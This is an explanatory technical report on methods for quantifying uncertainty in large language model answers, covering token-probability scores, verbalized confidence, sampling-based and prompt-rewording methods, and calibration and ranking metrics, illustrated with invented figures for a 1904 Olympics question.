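# Uncertainty quantification for large language models: heuristic, verbalized, output-variation and input-manipulation methods

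## What an uncertainty score is and how it is tested

Uncertainty quantification for large language models gives a model's answer an uncertainty score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is less reliable. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is true, and researchers call plausible but false output hallucination. A system can set a threshold and, when the score exceeds it, decline to answer, check an outside source, pass the question to a stronger model or hand it to a person. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists all of these uses.

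The example throughout is the question "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?" The answer is St. Louis. The Games were first awarded to Chicago and later moved, so a model could easily have learned the wrong answer, Chicago, from true sentences about the Games.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the question and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token, the token joins the text, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole answer y with T tokens, given the question x, is therefore a product:

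p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Suppose the model splits "St. Louis" into "St", "." and "Louis" and gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.99 and 0.98 (these figures, and all later ones for this question, are invented). Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first token, because "." and "Louis" are almost certain to follow "St". The product, 0.68, is the probability that the model writes exactly these tokens, not the probability that St. Louis is correct. The model also gives some probability to other wordings of the same answer, such as "Saint Louis" or "It was St. Louis".

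Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, each probability is raised to the power 1/T and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. For example, suppose the first token is "St" with probability 0.70, "Chicago" with 0.20 and "New" (as in New York) with 0.10. These probabilities are unchanged at temperature 1. At 0.5 they become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Wang and Zhang sample at temperature 1.0 when a method needs several different answers and at 0.1 when it needs just one. At 0.1, "St" would be drawn more than 99.99% of the time in this example, so sampling would be almost the same as greedy decoding.

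### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in an answer

Suppose ten samples at temperature 1 give St. Louis six times, Chicago three times and New York once. The spread of those answers gives one number for the question, regardless of whether the system shows the user St. Louis or Chicago. A confidence score applies to a particular answer. The simplest choice here would be that answer's share of the samples, or 0.6 for St. Louis and 0.3 for Chicago.

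Wang and Zhang write uncertainty as U(x) and confidence as C(x, y), where x is the query and y is the answer. When a method yields only U(x), they generate the answer separately at low temperature and convert the uncertainty into a confidence with a decreasing function. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes scores for a query from scores for a query–answer pair.

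Many papers use these terms more loosely. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) notes that some works use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) is probably the strictest, defining uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's predictions. Dispersion has no true value to check against, whereas confidence, the model's belief that its answer is correct, can be checked against whether the answer is right. So a test against right and wrong answers always tests the score as a measure of confidence, whatever the method's inventors call it.

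Theorists also divide uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the data and remains however much the model learns, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with more training data. Uncertainty between St. Louis and Chicago is epistemic. But if a prompt asks for any city that has hosted the Summer Olympics, a model may spread its probability over many valid answers even if it has learned them all. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) points out that when N valid answers are equally likely, each has probability 1/N, so a score based on sequence probability rises to log N even though no knowledge is missing. The textbook formula for separating the two components requires a probability distribution over the model's parameters, which is hard to approximate well because the parameters are so numerous and often inaccessible. In *The Origins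 of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the split too crude for language models. Abbasli and colleagues keep it as an approximation, because vague prompts, random decoding and ambiguous meanings contribute to both components at once.

### Four families of methods

A heuristic score starts from the token probabilities of one answer, such as the 0.68 above. Verbalized confidence is the model's own statement of how sure it is, requested in the prompt along with the answer, as in "St. Louis, 90%". Output variation methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. Input manipulation, also known as test-time augmentation, changes the question, for example to "Where did the 1904 Summer Games take place?" or "Name the host city of the 1904 Olympics." If the answer changes from St. Louis to Chicago when the question is reworded without changing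 its meaning, the original answer deserves less trust.

| Family | What it does | Access it needs | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic score | Applies a fixed formula to the token probabilities of one answer | White-box | One |
| Verbalized confidence | Asks the model to state its confidence | Black-box | One, or two if the request for confidence comes after the answer |
| Output variation | Compares several sampled answers to one prompt | Black-box; some versions also use token probabilities | Several |
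| Input manipulation | Compares answers to altered versions of the prompt | Usually black-box | Several, and often more to write the alterations |

For the two families that need several answers, Wang and Zhang use five, either all sampled from the same prompt or one each for the original question and four rewrites. The call counts in the table also exclude calls to the auxiliary models that compare the answers. These models are usually much smaller than the model under test, but they add computation.

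Black-box methods use only the text that the model returns. White-box methods also use token probabilities or internal states, such as the network's activations. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that withholds these signals, so a black-box method may be the only option for them. Kang and colleagues add a middle category, gray-box, for access to token probabilities but not the rest of the network. Ou and colleagues count such access as white-box, which is also how the term is used here.

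Published labels for the model access a method needs are not always reliable. Ou and colleagues' table lists SPUQ, an input-manipulation method that perturbs both the prompt and the temperature, as black-box, while Abbasli and colleagues' table lists it as "open-box", meaning that it depends on the model's raw token scores. Wang and Zhang ran SPUQ in a purely black-box benchmark. They measured the text similarity between the answer to the original question and the answers to its rewrites, and gave more weight to rewrites that stayed close to the original. At least this version is black-box, since it needs only text.

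The word "heuristic" has no fixed meaning in this literature. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) applies it to any score without a statistical guarantee, which would cover all four families. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) uses it for one specific technique, dividing a sequence's log-probability by its length. Ou and colleagues use "statistics and heuristics" for methods that train several networks or treat the parameters as random. In this report, a heuristic score is a fixed formula applied to the token probabilities of a single generated answer. Methods that train a classifier on the model's internal states or vary the model's parameters fall outside the four families, though other classifications give them their own groups.

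### Deciding which answers are correct

Researchers test an uncertainty score on questions with known answers. They mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, then compare the scores with the marks. Marking is easy for multiple-choice questions, but free-form answers require a way to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Output-variation methods need the same tool to compare samples with each other.

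A common choice is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two texts in order, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. "The 1904 Games took place in St. Louis, Missouri" entails "The 1904 Games took place in St. Louis" and contradicts "The 1904 Games took place in Chicago." The order matters because if the two St. Louis sentences are swapped, the premise no longer mentions Missouri, and the classifier may well give "neutral" the highest probability. Wang and Zhang run each pair in both directions and average the probabilities. A stricter rule treats two answers as equivalent only when each entails the other.

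The oldest way to mark answers is to compare strings. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, so it rejects "Saint Louis, Missouri" when the reference is "St. Louis". Overlap measures such as ROUGE give partial credit for shared words, but they can also give credit to wrong answers. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. Against the same reference, "Saint Louis, Missouri" scores 0.40 and "Chicago, not St. Louis" scores 0.67, because the wrong answer contains the whole reference.

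An NLI model or a second language model can judge the answers instead. Wang and Zhang use string rules to extract the chosen option in their multiple-choice test. For open questions, they give GPT-5.1 the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and it labels the answer correct or incorrect. A language-model judge handles paraphrase far better than word overlap does, but Kang and colleagues warn that it requires extra computation and may introduce biases. Errors in these labels are one reason benchmarks disagree. Liang and colleagues add that papers often do not state their marking rule explicitly, then compare their results with others obtained under a different rule.

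Besides correctness, Liang and colleagues list three things a score could track: whether a supplied document supports the answer, whether the question is answerable or ambiguous, and whether the model's different uncertainty signals agree. But 146 of the 159 papers in their survey test against correctness. Kang and colleagues observe that such a test targets epistemic uncertainty, because it checks whether the model could produce a valid answer. It would not reward a method for accurately measuring how many valid answers a question has.

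### Discrimination and calibration

Once every answer has a confidence score and has been marked correct or incorrect, the scores can be tested for discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of answers with a confidence of 80% should be correct.

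The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence (Wang and Zhang use ten), takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. An ECE of zero is ideal. The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the average of (C − m)², where C is the confidence and m is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lower Brier score is better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most.

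Suppose ten answers all carry a confidence of 90% and six are right. They share one bin, so ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a total of 3.30 and a Brier score of 3.30 / 10 = 0.33. All 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so AUROC is 0.5.

Lowering every score to 60% reduces ECE to 0. The Brier score improves by 0.09, the square of the old calibration gap, to 0.24. AUROC stays at 0.5 because the pairs are still tied. The score now has a perfect ECE but is no help in choosing which of the ten answers to trust. Liang and colleagues make the general point that a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy always has zero calibration error and no ranking value.

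Conversely, a score can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If the six right answers get 99% confidence and the four wrong ones get 95%, AUROC is 1 and a threshold at 97% would catch every mistake. But average confidence is 97.4% and accuracy is only 60%, so ECE with ten equal bins is 0.37, and anyone who read "95%" as a probability would trust four wrong answers. The Brier score is 0.36, which is worse than when all ten answers had 90% confidence.

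Good ranking is enough for a system that only needs to send its least reliable answers to a human reviewer, provided someone has chosen the threshold using examples with known answers. The score must also be calibrated if a person will read the number or a program will weigh it against the consequences of an error.

Calibration is also the easier of the two to fix afterwards. Many uncertainty scores don't range from 0 to 1 (a log-probability ranges from minus infinity to 0), and ECE is meaningful for them only after they are converted to that scale. Kang and colleagues describe several conversions, from simple rescaling between the lowest and highest observed values to fitting a logistic curve on labelled answers. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions per dataset for this kind of tuning and test on 500 others. A conversion that keeps the scores in the same order can change ECE a lot without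 changing AUROC, so an ECE figure reflects the conversion as well as the uncertainty method.

Some papers replace AUROC with the prediction rejection ratio, another ranking measure. It measures how quickly accuracy rises as the evaluator discards the most uncertain answers. A score of 0 matches discarding answers at random, and 1 matches discarding all the wrong answers first.

Liang and colleagues report that papers sometimes call a ranking result calibration, and Abbasli and colleagues caution that AUROC may be insensitive to calibration. Of the 146 papers in Liang and colleagues' survey that test against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures. Their results show whether the method puts answers in a useful order, but not whether answers given 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time.

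## Scores computed from token probabilities

An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and researchers have long treated the largest of these as the classifier's confidence. A language model similarly assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it generates one, so researchers could easily apply the same method. Liang and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on classifiers by Hendrycks and Gimpel and a 2021 paper on sequence models by Malinin and Gales for today's standard baselines. Scores also came from machine translation research. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) traces two common ones, perplexity and mean token entropy, to a 2020 translation paper by Fomicheva and colleagues.

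### The formulas

Write p_t for the probability that the model gave to the t-th of its answer's T tokens. The sequence probability is the product introduced earlier, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T. Two other scores adjust it for length:

Length-normalized probability = exp[(1/T) × (log p₁ + … + log p_T)]

Perplexity = exp[−(1/T) × (log p₁ + … + log p_T)]

Software usually stores the sequence probability as a negative log-likelihood, −(log p₁ + … + log p_T), because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to represent accurately. The length-normalized probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity, an uncertainty score, is the reciprocal of this confidence score, so both rank answers in the same order from most to least confident. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as unsure at each step as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

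It is easy to mistake whether a score rises or falls with uncertainty. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, subtract perplexity from 1 to turn it into an uncertainty score. But perplexity as they define it already rises with uncertainty, so the subtraction, at least as written, produces a score that falls as uncertainty rises.

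Entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not write. With the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary:

H_t = −Σ p(v | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁) × log p(v | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

Mean token entropy = (H₁ + … + H_T) / T

H_t is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

Two simpler scores suit questions that a single token can answer, such as multiple-choice questions. The maximum-probability score is the probability of the most likely token, and the margin score is that probability minus the probability of the second most likely token. With the earlier first-token probabilities of 0.70 for "St", 0.20 for "Chicago" and 0.10 for "New", the maximum probability is 0.70, the margin is 0.50 and the entropy is 0.80 (using natural logarithms).

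These scores can disagree. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to three candidate tokens on one question, and on another assigns 0.50 to one token and 0.05 to each of ten others. The maximum probability is 0.50 for both questions. The margin is 0.05 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so the first is far more uncertain by that score. Entropy is 0.86 nats for the first and 1.84 for the second, so the second is more uncertain by entropy because its probability is spread over more tokens.

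For longer answers, a method can average the token scores or keep only the score of the most uncertain token. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, credit Manakul and colleagues (2023) with proposing both versions for negative log-likelihood and entropy.

### Longer answers

Suppose a second model also answers "St. Louis", assigning probabilities of 0.90 to "St", 0.80 to "." and 0.95 to "Louis". The full stop gets only 0.80 because this model sometimes writes "St Louis". The product is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684. Its cube root, the length-normalized probability, is 0.881, and the perplexity is 1.135.

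The model could instead answer "It took place in the city of St. Louis", with a probability of 0.95 for each of the seven added words and the same probabilities as before for the last three tokens.

| Score | "St. Louis" | "It took place in the city of St. Louis" |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.684 | 0.478 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Perplexity | 1.135 | 1.077 |

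Both answers name the same city, so they are either both right or both wrong. The product is 30% lower for the longer answer only because it has more words. Length normalization removes that penalty but overcorrects. The longer answer now looks more reliable because its seven easily predicted words dilute the uncertainty in the city's name.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* calls length normalization an ad hoc solution, and *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* warns that it can introduce a new bias. Averaging over all tokens can also dilute the uncertainty. Citing earlier work, *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, says that about 20% of token positions contain most of the uncertainty. At the other positions, the top candidate often has a probability above 0.9. The paper therefore proposes averaging over only the most uncertain 20%.

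Whether to normalize by length seems to depend on the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalized ones for long answers, where the raw product becomes tiny, although the choice made little difference to its own method. *TokUR* (2025) reports that normalizing lowered AUROC on three sets of math problems, both for plain log-likelihood and for the paper's own score. Length alone, with shorter solutions counted as more reliable, was a competitive score on these problems. Presumably the model's longer solutions were more often wrong, and dividing by length removed that information. There is no reason to expect the same pattern in trivia questions, and length can also bias the correctness labels that benchmarks rely on.

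### One meaning in many wordings

The more serious defect is that a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) framed this problem as the difference between meaning and form. For the Olympics question, suppose a model gives "St. Louis" a probability of 0.40, "Saint Louis" 0.30, "It was St. Louis" 0.20 and "Chicago" 0.10. If it answers "St. Louis", the sequence probability is 0.40, although the three wordings that name that city total 0.90. On another question, the model might give three different cities probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The top answer's sequence probability is again 0.40, but here the model is uncertain which city is correct.

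In principle, the solution is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define the probability of an answer this way in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. This is easy for multiple choice, where Moore and colleagues sum over "A", "a", "A." and similar variants. For open answers, computing the exact sum is infeasible. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) note in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that modern vocabularies hold well over 100,000 tokens, which allows more than 10¹⁵ sequences of just three tokens. Semantic entropy, an output-variation method, estimates the sum from samples instead.

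A token-probability score measures how predictable the wording was to the model, so a correct answer in an unusual phrasing can score badly. A popular misconception can score well because the mistake appeared many times in the model's training data. The scores are still useful because predictability and correctness are correlated. When a model has learned a fact well, it usually divides its probability among few competing answers.

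### Weighting the tokens that matter

One group of repairs keeps the single answer but stops treating all its tokens alike. TokenSAR, the single-answer part of a method named SAR by Duan and colleagues (2024), replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

TokenSAR = −(w₁ × log p₁ + … + w_T × log p_T), with weights that add up to 1

According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, a token's weight is found by deleting the token and measuring how similar the question and answer remain to the original pair. A token whose loss barely changes the meaning gets a small weight. In the second model's "St. Louis", the weights might be 0.45 for "St", 0.05 for the full stop and 0.50 for "Louis". The score is then 0.084, equivalent to an average token probability of 0.919, compared with 0.881 when all three tokens count equally. The average is higher because the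 weighting removes most of the effect of uncertainty about the full stop. The full SAR method also compares whole sampled answers with one another, which makes it partly an output-variation method.

MARS, by Bakman and colleagues (2024), uses the same idea. According to Xia and colleagues, its weights come from a BERT model, a much smaller language model, and reflect the length of the answer and how much each token contributes to the answer's meaning.

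The gain can be small. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, Ou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.676 for sequence probability, 0.694 for mean token entropy, 0.710 for perplexity and 0.717 for MARS. The last two differ by about as much as the error in each figure. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, all four scores were below 0.5 when the model had to answer without showing its reasoning. But it solved so few of the problems that those figures have errors of about 0.05.

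Weighting also leaves part of the wording problem untouched. If a model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.30 as the first token, "St" can get at most 0.70. TokenSAR would count most of that loss, because "St" is part of the name, even though both spellings lead to the same city. (Claim-conditioned probability, a method for scoring individual claims, deals with alternative tokens more directly.)

### Scoring only the most likely answer

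Aichberger and colleagues argue instead that the plain sequence probability of the most likely answer is a good score, as long as it is not divided by length.

The argument starts from scoring rules, which grade a predicted distribution against an outcome. Under the usual logarithmic rule, the uncertainty that comes from the model's own output distribution is the entropy over all possible answers, and estimating it takes many samples. The zero-one rule checks only whether the outcome was the most likely answer, y*, so the same uncertainty becomes 1 − p(y* | x), which depends on one answer.

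Finding y* exactly would still mean searching every possible sequence, so G-NLL approximates it with the greedy answer and uses that answer's negative log-likelihood as the score. Greedy decoding can miss y* because the most likely first token need not begin the most likely complete answer. In a simulation with a 20-token vocabulary and four-token answers, where the true values could be computed, greedy decoding usually came close to the true value, whereas entropy estimates varied widely even with several samples.

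G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721 across two trivia-style datasets and one of elementary mathematics, using base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The best of the five methods that used ten samples, a version of semantic entropy, averaged 0.707. G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 comparisons and used roughly a tenth of the compute for generation.

G-NLL's advantage was clearest for short phrases. With a language model judging correctness, it averaged about 0.72 across the six models on short phrases and 0.62 on full sentences. Something about the full-sentence task other than the extra wording must have made errors harder to detect, because the second-best method, a version of semantic entropy that ignores wording, fell just as far, from 0.71 to 0.61.

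### What instruction tuning does to calibration

A base model, which has only been pretrained on text, tends to have well-calibrated next-token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% in cases where that answer is right 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would reduce the loss, so enough training should remove such errors wherever the model can easily learn the correction.

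Companies then train the base model to follow instructions, first on example responses (supervised fine-tuning) and often afterwards with reinforcement learning or a related method that favours preferred responses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how this training affects calibration in six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It used the probabilities the models gave to the four answer letters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned models given the same prompt. It rose to 0.22 when the prompt also used the chat template, the format that marks turns in a conversation. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with instruction tuning and by another 1.1 with the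 chat template.

Calibration worsened much more in some models than in others. From the base model to the tuned model with its chat template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

It is less clear which stage of training harms calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found overconfidence on MMLU after supervised fine-tuning alone. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models descended from Mistral-7B and found the base and supervised versions better calibrated than the one further trained on preferences. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration from repeated samples grouped by meaning, so the two results are not directly comparable, though they may be compatible. The loss argument implies calibration only on data that resemble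 the training data, and Huang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to differences between the fine-tuning examples and the test, along with a loss of diversity in the model's internal features.

Their partial remedy is label smoothing. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of the correct next token towards 1, whereas label smoothing spreads a small share of the target probability evenly over the vocabulary. This reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy. It helped the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models much less than the 8-billion-parameter model.

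Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how much instruction tuning harms calibration. Moore and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of 15 models and again found that tuning worsened the calibration of many of their measures on multiple-choice questions. When they asked one set of general-knowledge questions without options, tuning improved the calibration of some measures.

Tuning seems to harm discrimination less than calibration. In Aichberger and colleagues' tests on short phrases, with the same language-model judge, G-NLL had an average AUROC of about 0.73 on the three base models and 0.71 on their tuned versions. This drop is small compared with a tripling of ECE, though the datasets are different. If this holds generally, a tuned model's token probabilities are still useful for ranking answers, but they need recalibrating before they can be read as percentages. The same caution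 applies to newer reasoning models, since *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained with rewards for correct answers as systematically overconfident.

### Cost and access

The model already computes token probabilities to generate an answer, so turning them into a score takes almost no extra computation. Ou and colleagues rate the plain formulas as low in consumption and TokenSAR and MARS as medium. These weighted methods need extra computation to find the weights.

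Access to token probabilities is the bigger obstacle. Sequence probability and perplexity need only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, while exact entropy needs the whole distribution at every step. An interface that returns the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step is enough for the margin score and for a truncated entropy. Moore and colleagues, for example, compute entropy over the top 5 to 100 tokens after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. Many commercial models have text-only interfaces, which rule out every score in this family, along with P(True), the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

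## Asking the model how confident it is, from 2022

Asking a model how confident it is requires only a text interface, because the model gives its confidence as ordinary text. It also avoids the problem of different wordings for the same answer, because "80%" applies to the claim that the city was St. Louis, however the model spells the name. In 2022, researchers mostly tried either to train models to state their confidence or to infer it from token probabilities. By 2023, they were relying on prompts alone.

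### Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own accuracy

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to follow each answer with a confidence such as "61%". They used 21 kinds of arithmetic problem. Copying human expressions of confidence would not have helped, because GPT-3's difficulties with arithmetic are so different from people's.

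Lin and colleagues used GPT-3's accuracy on each type of problem as the confidence to train on, because a single right or wrong answer doesn't show how confident the model should have been. If GPT-3 solved 30% of the problems of one type, every answer to a problem of that type got the label 30%, including the correct ones. They admit this is crude, since an easy problem such as 10 × 10 gets a low label if most problems of its type are hard.

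The training set had about 10,000 examples, all from the addition and subtraction group. The tests used multiplication and division problems, and questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Confidence score | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
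| Normalized probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated number was clearly best on the first test but no better than a constant confidence level on the second. Even on the first test it was too low, because the training problems were harder for GPT-3, whose median accuracy was 21% on them and 65% on the test questions. Fine-tuning may not have been essential, since calibration was almost as good with 50 worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

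### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic's models judge their own answers. The model first answers a question. A second prompt repeats the question, gives the model's proposed answer, such as "St. Louis", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". The format allows only two replies, so the probability is not split among different spellings of the city's name.

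With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples made it reasonably calibrated in the largest model (52 billion parameters). Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

Another improvement was to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. For the Olympics question, the list might read St. Louis, Chicago, St. Louis, St. Louis, New York. Seeing the list helped considerably on short answers and less on computer programs and worked math solutions. Presumably it helps because the list shows how much the model's answers disagree, which output-variation methods measure directly.

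Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before seeing any proposed answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an extra output layer to predict the share that were correct. A model trained only on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.864 on that dataset but 0.606 on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. Adding LAMBADA and other tasks to the training raised the LAMBADA AUROC to 0.853. They also tried having the model state this probability as a percentage, but stopped when early experiments showed no major gain.

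### Five ways to ask

Later work got confidence estimates by prompting models that had not been trained to give them. The table shows the main formats, with invented replies to the Olympics question.

| Format | What the prompt requests | Possible reply | Confidence in St. Louis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | An answer and the probability that it is correct | St. Louis, 90% | 0.90 |
| Reasoning first | An explanation, then an answer and a probability | Chicago was awarded the Games, but they moved to St. Louis. St. Louis, 95% | 0.95 |
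| Several candidates | The K best guesses, each with a probability | St. Louis, 80%; Chicago, 30% | 0.80 |
| Full distribution | Possible answers plus "None of the above", with probabilities that sum to 1 | St. Louis, 0.70; Chicago, 0.20; None of the above, 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Hedging words | An answer and a phrase from a list | St. Louis, likely | 0.70, if the conversion table gives "likely" that value |

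A user can ask for the answer and a single probability in one prompt, or ask for the probability in a second message after the model answers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, also tried asking for it in a separate chat session, where the model sees "St. Louis" only as a possible answer. They call this self-probing, and it is based on the idea that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own.

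In the multi-step version of the reasoning format, the model states its confidence in each step, and the product of these values is its overall confidence. If the model is 95% sure that Chicago was awarded the Games and 90% sure that they moved to St. Louis, its overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Long explanations therefore tend to get low scores even if the model is confident in every step.

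Asking for several candidate answers makes the model produce alternatives before it gives a confidence number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, borrowed the idea from psychology, where considering the opposite view reduces overconfidence. But the confidence numbers can be inconsistent with each other. In the table, those for St. Louis and Chicago add up to 110%, although only one city hosted the Games.

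*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) deals with this by requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. The probability given to "none of the above" covers every answer that the model does not list. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) uses a version for math problems that allows fewer than five candidates. A possible weakness is the "none of the above" option, which Kadavath and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model chose too rarely in multiple-choice tests, even after seeing worked examples. Newer models may not have that bias.

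Hedging words such as "likely" need to be converted into probabilities. Tian and colleagues took one set of values from a social media survey in which 123 people gave a probability for each phrase. They based another set on the model's accuracy on separate questions, so if 60% of the answers it marked "likely" were right, "likely" became 0.60.

### What prompts alone achieved

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4.

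| Confidence score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Single number | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four candidates | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Words, converted by survey | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Words, converted by the model's record | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is often better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. But several of the models' interfaces withheld token probabilities, which the researchers instead estimated from ten samples, so the result strictly shows that stated confidence was better calibrated than a simple output-variation score. On TriviaQA and SciQ, the two methods ranked answers about equally well, as measured by how accuracy changes when the least confident answers are dropped. The calibration advantage was also less consistent for the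 open model Llama 2.

Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results. When simply asked for an answer and a confidence, GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.18 and an average AUROC of 0.627 over eight datasets that included arithmetic, law and ethics. GPT-3 had an ECE of 0.52, and its AUROC of 0.513 was barely better than guessing. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

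A model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. On GSM8K, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the problems when it reasoned before answering, and it stated 100% confidence every time. Right and wrong answers therefore had the same score, yet the ECE was only 0.064 because 100% is close to the overall accuracy.

No prompt was best in every case. Asking GPT-3.5 for several candidate answers gave an average ECE of 0.178 and an average AUROC of 0.652 across five datasets, compared with 0.250 and 0.564 when it was asked to reason first. Self-probing gave GPT-4 its most consistent improvement. Hybrid methods such as BSDetector, SteerConf and DiNCo combine stated confidence with other signals.

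Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, suggest that these early papers disagree because they used different prompts. They tested 17 prompts on 11 models and found that the scores' reliability depended strongly on how the question was asked. The choice of data probably matters too. Tian and colleagues tested only factual questions, and even there GPT-4's ECE ranged from 0.024 to 0.350 when it gave its confidence as a single number.

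### Overconfidence in small open models

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) audited open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters under five prompt variants. On one dataset, MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy for five instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B).

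The models got only 16% to 29% of those questions right, so they must have stated roughly 90% on average. Their stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities on the same questions. ECE was between 0.61 and 0.78 for stated confidence and between 0.09 and 0.50 for token probabilities.

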